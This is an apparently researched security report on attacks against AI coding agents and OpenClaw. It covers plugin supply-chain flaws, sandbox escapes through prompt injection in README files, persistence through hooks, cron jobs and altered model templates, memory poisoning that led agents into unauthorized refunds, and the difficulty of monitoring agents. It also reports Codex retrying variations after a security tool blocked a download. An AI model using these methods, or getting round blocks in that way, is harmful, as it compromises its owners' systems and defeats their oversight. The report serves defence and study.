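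AIR also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem. This claim is doubtful because OpenClaw had already patched a flaw that let a malicious skill's metadata direct files outside the skill's permitted area. AIR also has a commercial reason to stress the novelty, since it says that customers of its own marketplace were not affected. OpenAI published a matching fix, so the evidence for the flaw itself doesn't come only from AIR.

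### The vendors' responses to Plugin4Shell

AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June.

| Agent | Open source | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| Codex (command-line tool) | Yes | Fixed in version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | Mostly not | No fix found as of 27 September |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not fix it |

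Google is retiring Gemini CLI for most users and moved individual customers to its replacement, Antigravity CLI, in June. Anyone who still runs Gemini CLI with plugins from third-party repositories remains exposed. Copilot users were worse off in September because their product was not being replaced and GitHub still promised in its documentation that pinned plugins would not change.

OpenAI's fix is easier to check than Anthropic's because Codex is open source. The Codex changelog lists a public change called "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" (SHA is a type of hash). None of the nine entries in Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 mentions the fix, so outsiders have only AIR's account and Anthropic's confirmation to AIR. Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* describes how Anthropic accidentally shipped a file on 31 March that let people reconstruct more than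 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source, but that version predates the fix.

As of 18 September, the flaw had no CVE and none of the four vendors had published an advisory, according to Digital Matters. An organisation that relies on CVE alerts to decide what to update could easily have missed the flaw.

No attacker is known to have used Plugin4Shell, but an attack would be hard to notice afterwards because the agent's records would contain the correct pin. An investigator would have to compare the installed files with the reviewed commit.

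### Files that trusted programs act on

Plugin4Shell delivers harmful code to the agent. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) assumes that an outsider already influences the agent but a sandbox confines it. The sandbox usually lets a coding agent change files in the project folder and protects the rest of the computer.

Suppose a developer downloads a stranger's project and asks a coding agent to fix a bug in it. The project's README file contains a prompt injection, an instruction to add a build task to the project's settings. The agent adds the task to a settings file in the project folder, where it has permission to write. Later, the developer's code editor reads the file and runs the task. The editor is outside the sandbox, so the task runs with the developer's full permissions, even though the agent never left the sandbox.

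Editors behave this way because developers want to build, test and start programs without typing the commands each time, and project files have long contained those commands. The practice assumes that a person wrote the settings, or at least reviewed them. Cohen and colleagues argue that the danger from an agent therefore extends to "everything the agent can write that the host later trusts".

Pillar's seven findings differ in how the agent's influence got out.

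| Product | How the restriction failed | Response listed by Pillar |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | An extension outside the sandbox ran a copy of Python that the agent had altered in the project | Fixed, with an advisory |
| Cursor | The sandbox protected Git's settings by folder name, but Git accepts other names for that folder | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Cursor ran commands from a hook file, which tells a program what to run when certain events occur | Fixed in version 3.0.0, as CVE-2026-48124 |
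| Antigravity | The host ran a task file that the agent had written | Accepted as valid but downgraded |
| Antigravity | A list of forbidden macOS features left some dangerous ones available | Accepted as valid but downgraded |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The agent could send requests to Docker, which runs outside the sandbox with high privileges | Fixed, with one advisory |
| Codex | An allowlist approved a Git command by its name and ignored its options | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty for a high-severity bug |

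The flaw involving the renamed Git folder depended on fsmonitor, a Git setting that names a helper program to detect changed files. The agent could write that setting into a Git folder that Cursor's rules did not recognise, and Cursor's Git extension then started the helper outside the sandbox.

Pillar says that in "almost every case" the agent only had to write something for a trusted program. Four of the seven findings clearly fit that description (the three that affected only Cursor and the one involving Antigravity's task file). The other three look more like flaws that OpenClaw had patched in its Docker settings, its command allowlist and its list of forbidden Gateway changes. The resemblance is good evidence that these weaknesses come from how people build agent platforms in general, although seven findings chosen by one company can't show how common they are.

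Pillar's researchers reproduced the escapes themselves and describe no attacks on real users. Cursor and Antigravity are both proprietary.

### How this differs from a race condition

In OpenClaw's file races, the attacker made a correct check out of date, so the file ended up somewhere the sandbox should have protected. A task file or hook belongs in the project folder, so the check is still correct after the write. The attacker doesn't need to win a race, and the editor might not read the file until the following week.

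Flaws that involve a permitted write are also harder to fix because, unlike OpenClaw's races, they have no faulty check to repair. The vendor has to either stop the agent from writing certain files or change what other programs do with them. Blocking the writes requires a complete list of files that some program might execute, and such a list can easily miss one, as Cursor's trouble with renamed Git folders shows.

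OpenClaw may be vulnerable to the same pattern when the workspace is also a programming project. After mirror mode copies the agent's changes back to the owner's computer, an editor or Git could act on them.

### Whether these count as vulnerabilities

Google put both Antigravity reports in a category called "Other valid security vulnerabilities" and praised their quality. It downgraded them because it considered them difficult to exploit. An attacker would have to deceive the developer, or the developer would have to trust a repository containing a prompt injection. Pillar's July list gives no fix for either.

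The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports Pillar's reply that trusting a poisoned repository is the everyday risk these agents create. Pillar has the better argument on that point, because developers often open strangers' code, and asking an agent to explain it is one of the main uses of the product. Google could more reasonably point out that the attack also requires the model to follow the planted text, which it may not do.

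Google has treated another flaw that depends on a malicious repository more seriously. The security company Wiz found the flaw, which it named GhostApproval, in six coding assistants. It allows a malicious repository to lead the agent to act outside its workspace. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* reports that Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the flaw critical or high and fixed it, and that there was no evidence of exploitation. The two sets of flaws may differ in other ways that affect their severity, but a flaw that requires a malicious repository can evidently still be rated high or critical.

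Anthropic closed two related reports about Claude Code, now CVE-2026-35020 and CVE-2026-35022, as "Informative". It compared the behaviour to Git's credential helper, a setting that names a program for Git to run when it needs a password. By this comparison, running the configured program is intended behaviour. Phoenix Security accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion, because the credential helper has had seven CVEs since 2020 and Git added protections after each one.

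The defence is strongest when the computer's owner wrote the setting, and much weaker when the setting came from a stranger's project or from an agent following a stranger's instructions. The program that reads the file usually can't distinguish these cases. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that in September researchers described eight flaws that let the Git settings in a repository received from someone else run commands through seven coding agents. Four were still unpatched at publication.

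### What would close the gap

One remedy is to ignore a project's settings until the user trusts the project. OpenAI extended this rule in Codex 0.169.0 on 13 November, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026). When a script starts Codex in an untrusted folder, Codex now keeps the project's configuration and tool servers disabled, even if the script has given it permission to write there. This protects people who run an agent on unfamiliar code, but it does less when an agent changes the settings of a project the user already trusts.

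Cohen and colleagues recommend asking the user before an agent creates or changes a file that can start a program on the host. That would have interrupted the attack in the example if the developer had read the prompt. But coding agents routinely edit build and test settings, so the prompts would be frequent and mostly for harmless changes. Developers would probably start approving them without reading them.

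Their other main suggestion is to run the helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent. If the editor then ran a task planted in the settings file, the task would have no more access than the agent does. This protection would not depend on anyone paying attention, but it would be harder to build because the editor, its extensions, Git and Docker come from different developers, and many of them need the wide access that the sandbox blocks.

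## How a compromise outlasts patching and removal

An OpenClaw update keeps the owner's settings, skills and memory, and would normally leave the operating system's scheduled jobs unchanged. Deleting a malicious skill also doesn't undo any changes it may have made outside its own folder.

### Where an attacker can remain

The most familiar hiding places are the operating system's lists of programs to run at startup, at login or at set times. Malware has long added itself to these lists. Agent platforms give attackers new ways to do this, such as the Claw Chain write race, which could have altered a startup script. The agent can also add the entry itself. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), a set of security tests for agents like OpenClaw, includes tasks in which a background job keeps copying the workspace to an outside destination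 after the owner's session ends.

A compromise can also persist in the platform's own configuration, for example in allowlist entries that an attacker added using a stolen token. A less obvious place is a ".env" file, which many programs read for settings when they start. CraftedSignal, a threat feed that summarises advisories, reports that in OpenClaw versions before 2026.4.9, such a file in the workspace could change where the platform looked for updates and for ClawHub. In versions before 2026.3.31, it could also make OpenClaw load hooks (commands triggered by events) from a folder the attacker controlled. OpenClaw has fixed both flaws, but before then, an owner who updated to remove an intruder might have downloaded the update from the intruder's server.

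OpenClaw also keeps several plain text files that shape the agent's behaviour. According to Li and colleagues, SOUL.md contains its personality and guidelines, MEMORY.md contains what it has learned, and the model receives both at startup. The agent edits these files as it works, so a new line in one of them is normal. Guo and colleagues describe two real skills, moltbookagent and publish-dist, designed to redefine the agent's identity. A helper script changed the agent's prompt to give it a new purpose, which was to serve the attacker's project, collect other agents' system prompts and spread the project to them.

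Stolen credentials leave nothing on the host to find, and cleaning the machine does not stop them from working.

### A scheduled task that outlived its skill

According to Unit 42, some early "auto-updater" skills on ClawHub left behind a scheduled job for cron, the standard scheduler on Mac and Linux computers. Cron keeps its jobs in its own files and runs them without OpenClaw. The owner could therefore restart the computer, update the platform, delete the skill and start a new conversation without affecting the job. Uninstalling OpenClaw probably would not have stopped it either, unless the job depended on one of OpenClaw's files.

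The skill was disguised as an automatic updater, so an owner who found its new scheduled job would have reason to expect it and might leave it alone.

### A hook that runs in every session

One of the 703 real malicious skills in MalSkillBench, project-init, had a setup script that added a hook to Claude Code's settings file. The hook configured the agent to download and run code from the attacker whenever a session began.

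Guo and colleagues point out that after a single use of the project-init skill, every later session ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. Because the hook downloaded the code each time, the attacker could also change the code without touching the victim's computer.

The hook was in the settings file, not in the skill's folder, so deleting the skill would probably have left it in place. Updating the coding agent would probably have left it too, since updates normally keep the user's settings. Restarting the computer would only have delayed the hook's code until the next session. Starting a new conversation, which many people try first when an assistant misbehaves, would have run it again.

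Claude Code reads settings from the user's home folder and individual projects. If the skill changed a project's settings file, the hook could also have reached colleagues who received a copy of that project.

### A website that could alter a local model

NemoClaw, Nvidia's tool for running OpenClaw inside an OpenShell sandbox, can use Ollama to run a model on the owner's computer instead of using a commercial service. In August 2026, *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) showed that a web page could take control of Ollama and plant lasting instructions in the model. Itach and Luz work for Oasis Security, which Cyera agreed in July to buy.

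Ollama does not require a password. It keeps web pages out by checking that a request is addressed to a local name and that the page sending it belongs to a permitted site. Ollama normally accepts connections only from its own machine, but the sandbox's container could not reach it that way. NemoClaw therefore made Ollama listen on every network interface, which turns off the name check.

The attacker got past the remaining check with DNS rebinding, which changes where a web address leads. The victim opens a page on the attacker's domain, and the attacker then points that domain at the victim's own computer. The browser still treats the domain as the same site, so the page can send requests to Ollama, which accepts them because the page and the destination have the same name. Ollama had added a separate name check after a similar disclosure in 2024, but NemoClaw's setting turned it off.

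Itach and Luz considered adding a hidden system prompt to the model, but OpenClaw sends its own system prompt, which replaces any stored with the model. They instead changed the model's chat template, which Ollama uses to turn the messages in a conversation into the text the model reads. Their version kept the original formatting and added a sentence of the attacker's choice to every system prompt, including OpenClaw's.

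In the demonstration, the agent received the same request before and after the web page was opened, and its second answer contained the planted marker. This proves that the planted text reached the model and affected its answer. It does not show how reliably a model would obey a harmful instruction planted in the same place, such as one to put security flaws in the owner's code.

The altered template is part of the stored model, so starting a new conversation does not clear it. Callahan reports in *NemoClaw’s Deployment Wrapper Exposed Local AI Agents to Drive-By Hijacking* that it also survives a reboot. It affects any other program that uses the same model. Resetting the sandbox would not remove the template, because the model is outside the sandbox.

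The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) reports that, according to Luz, version 0.0.35 fixed the flaw on macOS and Linux. Windows had no fix as of 25 August, only a warning during installation. Nobody had reported an attack by then. The fix changes who can reach Ollama, so it probably wouldn't repair a template that had already been altered. Deleting the model and downloading it again from its publisher should replace the template.

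The official record of the flaw, CVE-2026-65105, gives owners little reason to do this. As reproduced in stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), it lists information disclosure and denial of service and rates the harm to integrity as "none", although the researchers had changed the model. Under the standard CVSS formula, the record's ratings give a score of 8.1, and counting serious harm to integrity would raise it to 8.8. The omission of the model change matters more than the score, because someone who reads only the record could update NemoClaw and never check the model.

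An owner can check for the change by requesting the template from Ollama and comparing it with the publisher's version, though few owners would think to do so. The attacker can make the same request before changing the template. Luz's statement in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026) that the change is "one layer beneath anything a guardrail or an operator can see" is therefore slightly too strong.

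The table compares the three cases. "Probably" marks results that follow from where the change is stored, where nobody has reported a test.

| Attacker's change | After a restart | After an update | After an uninstall | In a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled task from an auto-updater skill | Runs again on schedule | Probably remains | Remains when the owner removes the skill | Unaffected |
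| Session hook from project-init | Runs at the next session | Probably remains | Probably remains when the owner removes the skill | Runs again |
| Altered template through NemoClaw | Remains | Probably remains, though the fix blocks new changes | Probably remains as long as Ollama keeps the model | Applies from the first message |

### Experiments on poisoned memory

A false memory also lasts into new conversations, but it works only if the model uses it. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a working copy of OpenClaw connected to Gmail, local files and the payment service Stripe in test mode. The tests targeted 12 harmful outcomes, including unauthorized refunds and emailing out a passport scan.

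The researchers planted content in the agent's memory, identity files or skills in one session, then sent a request designed to trigger it in a later session. For example, they had the agent record that the owner regularly issued certain refunds, then asked for "the usual refund pass". The agent issued the refunds without asking. Without the false memory, it treated the same refunds as a serious financial step and asked for confirmation. The table shows how often each model carried out the harmful action without stopping to check, averaged over five runs.

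| What the researchers planted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| False memory | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Altered identity files | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Malicious skill | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

Half of the memory tests took place within a single conversation, so they did not measure persistence. Excluding them raises the average for false memories from 74.4% to about 79%. In the skill tests, Opus 4.6 followed harmful written instructions in 3.3% of cases but ran harmful scripts in every case, because it did not read the scripts first.

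These rates apply to an attacker who can already give the agent instructions. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied an outsider who controls only a document that the user asks an assistant to read. They made 700 pairs, each combining a false memory about the user with a document such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code, and tested six models. One false memory might be that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address.

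When models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories about preferences and beliefs, and 91.5% of those meant to change an agent's actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively. The researchers then started new sessions without the document. When a new request was related to the false memory, a separate memory-selection program retrieved it at least 90% of the time. Agents in a simulated OpenClaw environment acted on a retrieved memory in 60% to 89% of related tasks, depending on the model.

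An attack has to succeed at every stage, so the combined rates are lower. For related requests, these rates ranged from 41.0% to 73.9% for attacks on the assistant's answers and from 3.0% to 66.0% for attacks on its actions. For unrelated requests, no combined rate exceeded 5%. A false memory about file exports may therefore do nothing for weeks, until the owner exports a file. A scheduled task is more dependable for the attacker, but it leaves an entry that looks more like malware.

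The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 depend heavily on the test. In *ZoneClaw* (2026), a study of agents similar to OpenClaw, the model stored the attacker's claims every time in six of eight settings, and 85% and 63% of the time in the other two. Attacks in later sessions then succeeded in 53% to 100% of trials, with 15 trials per setting. Some of those sessions were scheduled tasks that the user did not start. Pulipaka and colleagues found that the rates depend strongly on how the software presents documents and memory tools. But Claude stayed fairly resistant to their action attacks even when they changed that setup, so the wording of the planted text probably also matters.

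Other studies also found high success rates, although each defined success differently. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports an average of 50.46% across two agents, with more success against agents that read and wrote memory more freely. Across the ten agents tested in *MemPoison* (2026), poisoned memory moved between 55% and 67% of responses towards the attacker's target. *MemoryDojo* (2026) found large differences between memory systems, but none resisted every attack.

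Some evidence suggests that having many correct memories helps protect an agent from poisoned ones. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested older models and found that a Llama model with many correct memories never acted on the poisoned ones when it retrieved three examples per request. When it retrieved ten, the attack succeeded 27% of the time. An owner with a long history of normal use may therefore be safer than a new one, if the system retrieves few memories at once.

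Defences had mixed results. Pulipaka and colleagues automatically generated stronger warnings for the system prompt, which cut the rate at which Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese model, stored false preferences and beliefs to 6.2%. An attack adapted to those warnings raised the rate to 64.6%. Wang and colleagues told OpenClaw's agent to wait for the owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files. The success rate of malicious changes fell from 87% to 5%, but the rate for legitimate changes also fell, from 100% to about 6%. Fewer legitimate changes would be lost in ordinary use if the owner answered the approval requests, but the owner would then have to recognise false memories, which is difficult when they read like ordinary preferences.

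### Cleaning up in the right order

Suppose an owner who uses OpenClaw to handle invoices learns that an auto-updater skill installed three weeks ago was malicious. The owner deletes the skill and updates OpenClaw. The scheduled task it created keeps running, and any passwords already sent to the attacker still work. Updating before investigating may also overwrite files that would have shown what the attacker did.

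A safer cleanup starts with disconnecting the computer from the network while leaving it on. This stops the task from sending more files or downloading new code. Switching the computer off would erase traces of running programs from memory, and restarting it could run whatever the attacker added to the startup list. The owner should also disconnect any other machines that the Gateway controls.

Opening a new session to ask the agent what went wrong could trigger a hook like the one in project-init. An agent with a false memory or an altered template could also give a misleading answer.

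Next, the owner copies the evidence before deleting anything. A copy of the whole disk is best. Otherwise, the most useful items are OpenClaw's folder, the workspace, the scheduled jobs, the settings of any coding agents, the local models' templates and the logs. Their dates can show when the attacker arrived and which accounts they could reach, and help the owner choose a backup from before the attack. The copy needs careful storage, since it may contain malware and readable passwords.

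A thief can still use stolen passwords after the computer is isolated, so copying the disk should not delay revocation for long. The owner can start with the most urgent accounts while the copy runs, because changing a bank password does not alter the evidence on the computer. The owner has to do this on a different, clean device, since malware on the infected computer could collect the new passwords too.

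The email password is usually the first to change, because whoever controls the email account can reset other passwords. The owner should also sign out of all sessions, since a stolen browser cookie may keep working after a password change. Keys for AI services, chat accounts and the Gateway need replacing as well. Nobody can change the private key of a cryptocurrency wallet, so the owner has to move the money to a new wallet.

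Revoking access is less reliable on old versions of OpenClaw. CraftedSignal describes a flaw in versions before 2026.4.15 that kept a replaced Gateway token valid until the Gateway restarted. Another flaw, in versions before 2026.4.8, let previously paired machines reconnect and run privileged commands without proper authorisation. An owner with one of these versions should keep the old Gateway offline and not rely on a new token to lock the attacker out. The owner should also check their online accounts, because an attacker may have added a rule that forwards their email, and nothing done to the computer would remove it.

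Once the urgent accounts are safe, the owner can inspect the copied files for scheduled tasks, startup entries, allowlist changes, hooks and unfamiliar skills. OpenClaw has its own scheduler, so the owner needs to check its task list as well as the operating system's. Memory files take the longest to check because a false entry about refund habits can look just like a real one. Comparing them with a backup from before the skill was installed narrows the search to lines added since then.

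An inspection finds only the changes the owner thinks to look for, and an attacker who could run commands may have made others. The dependable remedy is to erase the computer, reinstall the operating system and install a current version of OpenClaw from its official source. Patching at this stage stops the attacker from returning through a known flaw. The owner then downloads any local models again, restores documents, reinstalls only the skills still needed and restores memory files after reading them. Restoring a complete backup made after the malicious skill arrived could restore the attacker's access. The owner should give the agent new keys only after the rebuild, because giving them to the old installation would expose them.

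A full rebuild is not always necessary. If someone changed a model's template through the NemoClaw flaw but the agent did not escape its sandbox, replacing the model and closing off access to Ollama may be enough to secure the computer. The owner would still need to review what the agent did while using the altered template, because any flawed code it wrote under the attacker's instructions would remain in the owner's projects.

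## Why monitoring struggles to tell an attacker from the agent

Most companies rely on endpoint detection and response (EDR) to notice a compromise. This software runs on each computer, records activity, and blocks or reports anything that matches its rules. Security companies wrote many of those rules to catch intruders and malware, which open shells, download programs and read stored passwords, as agents now do for their owners.

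### One intrusion in the records

Conventional monitoring produces four main kinds of record:

- Process records list which program started which other program, with what command and under which account.
- File records list which program opened, created or changed a file.
- Network records list which program connected to which address. They usually omit the content, because encryption hides it.
- Account records, kept by services such as email providers, list sign-ins and the login or token behind each one.

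Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) describes an attack in which a poisoned skill leads to stolen tokens and then to a lasting configuration change. The table applies that sequence to an agent that handles invoices and shows it beside a legitimate request to summarise new invoices every Monday.

| Record | Malicious invoice skill | Legitimate weekly summary |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The agent opens a shell, which downloads and runs a "helper" | The agent opens a shell, which downloads and runs a PDF reader |
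| File | The helper reads the file that holds the owner's email token | The mail tool reads the same file to sign in |
| Network | The helper sends the token to an outside server | The mail tool sends the token to the mail provider |
| Account | The attacker searches the inbox with the token | The agent searches the inbox with the token |
| File and process | The skill adds a scheduled job that runs the helper again | The agent adds a scheduled job that runs the summary |

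The two columns differ only in details, such as the server's address and where the attacker signs in from. These records cover the whole intrusion, but an analyst would have to know already that the helper was malicious to follow it, because agents produce all five kinds of event every day.

In July 2026, Elastic, a security software company, found an equally ambiguous real case on a developer's Mac. A shell running under Claude Code sent a username and password to an address at a free tunnel service, which makes a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. The session, which used a setting that skips approval prompts, then fetched some spending figures, opened another tunnel through Cloudflare and installed macOS startup entries that kept the tunnels running. This activity could have come from an intruder or from a developer who wanted to check a private dashboard from elsewhere,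 and Elastic did not settle on either explanation. Several of its rules flagged parts of the sequence, but none covered all of it.

### Valid identity, varied behaviour and missing reasons

The agent's identity remains valid even when an attacker controls the agent. Unit 42 points out that a malicious skill can act through the agent's own signed-in sessions, so a mail provider receives a valid token from the usual computer.

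In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) measured how much the operating system's records help to tell attacks from harmless updates. They compared 21 runs in which planted content made an agent alter its own memory, instructions or settings with 21 harmless runs of matching tasks. In all 42, the records identified the changed file and showed that the agent had changed it, so knowing who made the change did not distinguish the attacks from the harmless updates.

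Normal behaviour also varies widely, and some of it resembles an attack. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examined alerts from Windows computers over one week in June. Among rules that blocked activity started by AI agents, credential-theft rules accounted for 56.2% of hits, counted by machine, and suspicious-execution rules for 28.8%. For instance, a popular browser-automation skill decrypted the browser's stored data, which is also how an infostealer gets passwords.

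In another case, Codex tried to download Python from the official Python website with a Windows tool that attackers often misuse. When Sophos' software blocked the attempt, Codex tried variations and then switched to a different tool. Sophos notes that this kind of persistence used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script.

Commands that explore a computer or network cause the same trouble. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six related agents in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* and found that such attacks succeeded more than 65% of the time on average. They say this is partly because an administrator looking for a fault might run the same commands.

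Finally, conventional logs omit the reason for an action. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a detection system at Uber, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a work ticket. If the agent then reads the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and sends a web request, an EDR tool can record both actions, but an analyst would need the prompt to know that neither had anything to do with the ticket.

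Sometimes the records do not show whether an agent was responsible. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviewed 86 customer cases from the year to June 2026 that analysts had tagged as AI-related. Of these, 34 were confirmed attacks, mostly fake AI software, 25 were harmless AI developer tools that set off detections, and 27 mentioned AI only incidentally. In two cases involving malicious packages, Sophos could confirm that the package had run but not whether a person or an agent had installed it.

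### Why a 99% accurate detector raises mostly false alarms

Because attacks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real detections, as they do with skill scanners. Suppose a company's agents take one million actions, of which 100 are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of the malicious actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would raise 99 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones.

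The monitor catches 99 attacks and also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless actions. The security team therefore receives 10,098 alerts, and slightly less than 1% of them correspond to attacks.

If *p* is the malicious share of actions, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is this small, lowering *f* raises that share far more than raising *d* does. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add one real alert, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, so roughly half the alerts would be real.

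Axelsson made this argument in 2000 in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. For a small network with two intrusions a day, he calculated that even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. The paper also cited research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false, though nobody had run the same experiments with security staff.

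Analysts can improve these odds by grouping alerts by session. Suppose the million actions came from 10,000 sessions of 100 actions each, and the malicious ones came from ten sessions with ten each. A harmless session would produce one false alert on average, and a compromised session would produce about eleven alerts in total, so the ten compromised sessions would be easy to find if false alarms occurred at random. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, as they did in the Codex session that set off one alert after another while trying to install Python.

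### Which Claw Chain steps should stand out

Cyera argues that each step of Claw Chain "looks like normal agent behavior to traditional controls". Its announcement includes no test against a monitoring product, but readers can check the claim against what each flaw does, because the flaws leave different traces.

Cyera is probably right that monitoring struggles to spot the foothold, because a sandbox exists to run code and a malicious plugin's code starts in the same way as any other. The heredoc flaw is also hard to detect. The shell fills in the secret itself, which need not involve opening a file or making a connection, and the secret appears only in output that returns to the agent.

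The ownership flaw involved a false statement in a request between two programs on the same computer, so conventional network monitoring would be unlikely to capture the request's contents. OpenClaw's logs could have exposed the false statement if they recorded both the token and the action, because they would show a non-owner's token next to a job that only the owner was allowed to schedule.

The two file races should be much easier to notice. Operating system monitoring can record which file OpenClaw actually opened, whatever path the agent requested. A rule against file tools touching anything outside the workspace would not depend on anyone's intentions, but it would need exceptions for OpenClaw's own settings and logs, which are among the files an attacker would most want. An attacker who repeatedly swapped a folder for a link to win the race would also leave an odd pattern.

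A write to a startup folder should also stand out, because few programs have a good reason to make one. A rule in Sophos' software blocked Cursor from placing a script there, although Sophos could not determine what the script was for.

Stolen data also has to leave the computer, and a connection to an address that the skill's documentation doesn't mention is a useful warning sign. But attackers can use an address the agent already contacts. Unit 42 describes a group of early ClawHub skills that sent out cryptocurrency private keys through Telegram's bot API. Many owners talk to OpenClaw through Telegram, so a connection to it would attract little attention.

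Cyera's claim is therefore too broad for an installation that has a sandbox and rules about the sandbox's boundary. It is closer to the truth for a default installation, because if the agent may open any file its owner can, opening one outside the workspace doesn't break a rule.

### What detection studies have measured

Chen and colleagues tested existing detectors on a small agent modelled on OpenClaw. Their attacks changed the agent's memory, instructions or settings. In 35 of the 55 attack runs, a manipulated model made the change, and in the other 20 the researchers made it directly under the agent's account. The 60 harmless runs covered coding, research, computer administration and general assistance.

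| Detector | What it looks for | Attacks caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Files that have changed | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Activity that matches fixed rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | Unusual links between processes and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| CART (a decision tree) | Features of file writes, such as size and timing | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

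UNICORN could not assess every run, and the decision tree applied only to attacks that wrote to a file in a measurable way. AIDE flagged all 32 harmless runs in which the agent updated its own files and none of the 28 in which it didn't. AIDE is designed to detect changes, but an agent with a memory changes its files as part of its work.

Detectors do better when they combine system calls with the agent's transcript (its prompts, answers and tool calls). *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded both for 4,047 sessions with the same Claude model, covering 17 kinds of attack. It scored detectors by how often they would rank a malicious session above a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

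Falco's default rules scored about 0.57. XGBoost, a common machine-learning method, scored 0.75 on types of attack it had not trained on using system calls alone, and 0.85 when it also used the transcript. A small language model that the researchers trained to judge system calls scored highest on unfamiliar attacks, at 0.922.

Some attacks were easier to detect from transcripts, and others from system calls. When a tool secretly copied credentials into a log file, the copying did not appear in the transcript, and detectors averaged 0.586 with the transcript but 0.976 with system calls. When an attack altered the references that an agent retrieved, the transcript was more useful (0.906 against 0.703). The typical malicious session matched the typical harmless one on the most informative system-call measures, and only the extreme values differed.

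These scores measure how well detectors rank sessions, so a company cannot use them to estimate how many false alarms it is likely to get. King and colleagues also ran every session in its own container with its own recorder. They exclude agents that were already running when recording began, and many owners run OpenClaw's Gateway that way.

Uber's ADR is the monitoring system most thoroughly tested in a real company. It reads the histories that Cursor, Cline and Claude Code store on each computer and reconstructs the prompt, the model's reasoning and the tool calls. A language model quickly screens every session. A second check, which uses more compute, then investigates suspicious sessions and can consult a tool's source code and the company's policies.

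In a test with 42 malicious tasks and 260 harmless ones, ADR caught 67% of the attacks with no false alarms. The three systems it was compared with raised up to 40 false alarms. On AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection, ADR caught every attack and raised three false alarms in 93 tasks.

ADR raised no false alarms on 260 tasks, but its true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 1.1%. At Uber, where ADR processes more than 10,000 sessions a day, that rate would mean as many as 115 false alarms daily. ADR also missed a third of the attacks, which Li and colleagues accepted to keep false alarms low. Its sensor normally collects data once an hour, so an attacker could use a stolen password before anyone saw the alert.

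*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) monitors the agent from outside instead of relying on its saved history. The software reads the agent's messages to and from the model, records its system calls and connects the two by timing, matching text and which process started which. A second model then reviews the result. In one test, a project's README file led an agent to a web page with a hidden instruction to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model identified the attack. The software slowed ordinary tasks by an average of 2.9%. The demonstration is encouraging, but one attack is too few to estimate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

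Watching a skill's behaviour also helps before it is installed. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) found that evidence from running skills improved a scanner more than any other single addition. The full system caught 85% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged five of 60 harmless ones.

### Advice from endpoint-security teams

Sophos recommends adjusting some rules for known agents but leaving others unchanged, because decrypting browser passwords or writing to a startup folder is risky whoever does it. Elastic advises analysts not to dismiss a serious alert just because Claude or Cursor started the activity. It suggests reconstructing the whole session and recording both an innocent and a hostile explanation when the evidence supports both.

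A rule that Elastic (2026) published in February gives critical priority to any alert from Elastic's endpoint software if an AI tool, including OpenClaw, caused the alert or directly started the program that did. Given how often harmless agents set off Sophos' rules, this could fill the top of an analyst's queue with false alarms. It could also miss a suspicious program that an agent starts indirectly, such as through a shell. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* instead emphasises the full process tree, which includes programs started this way.

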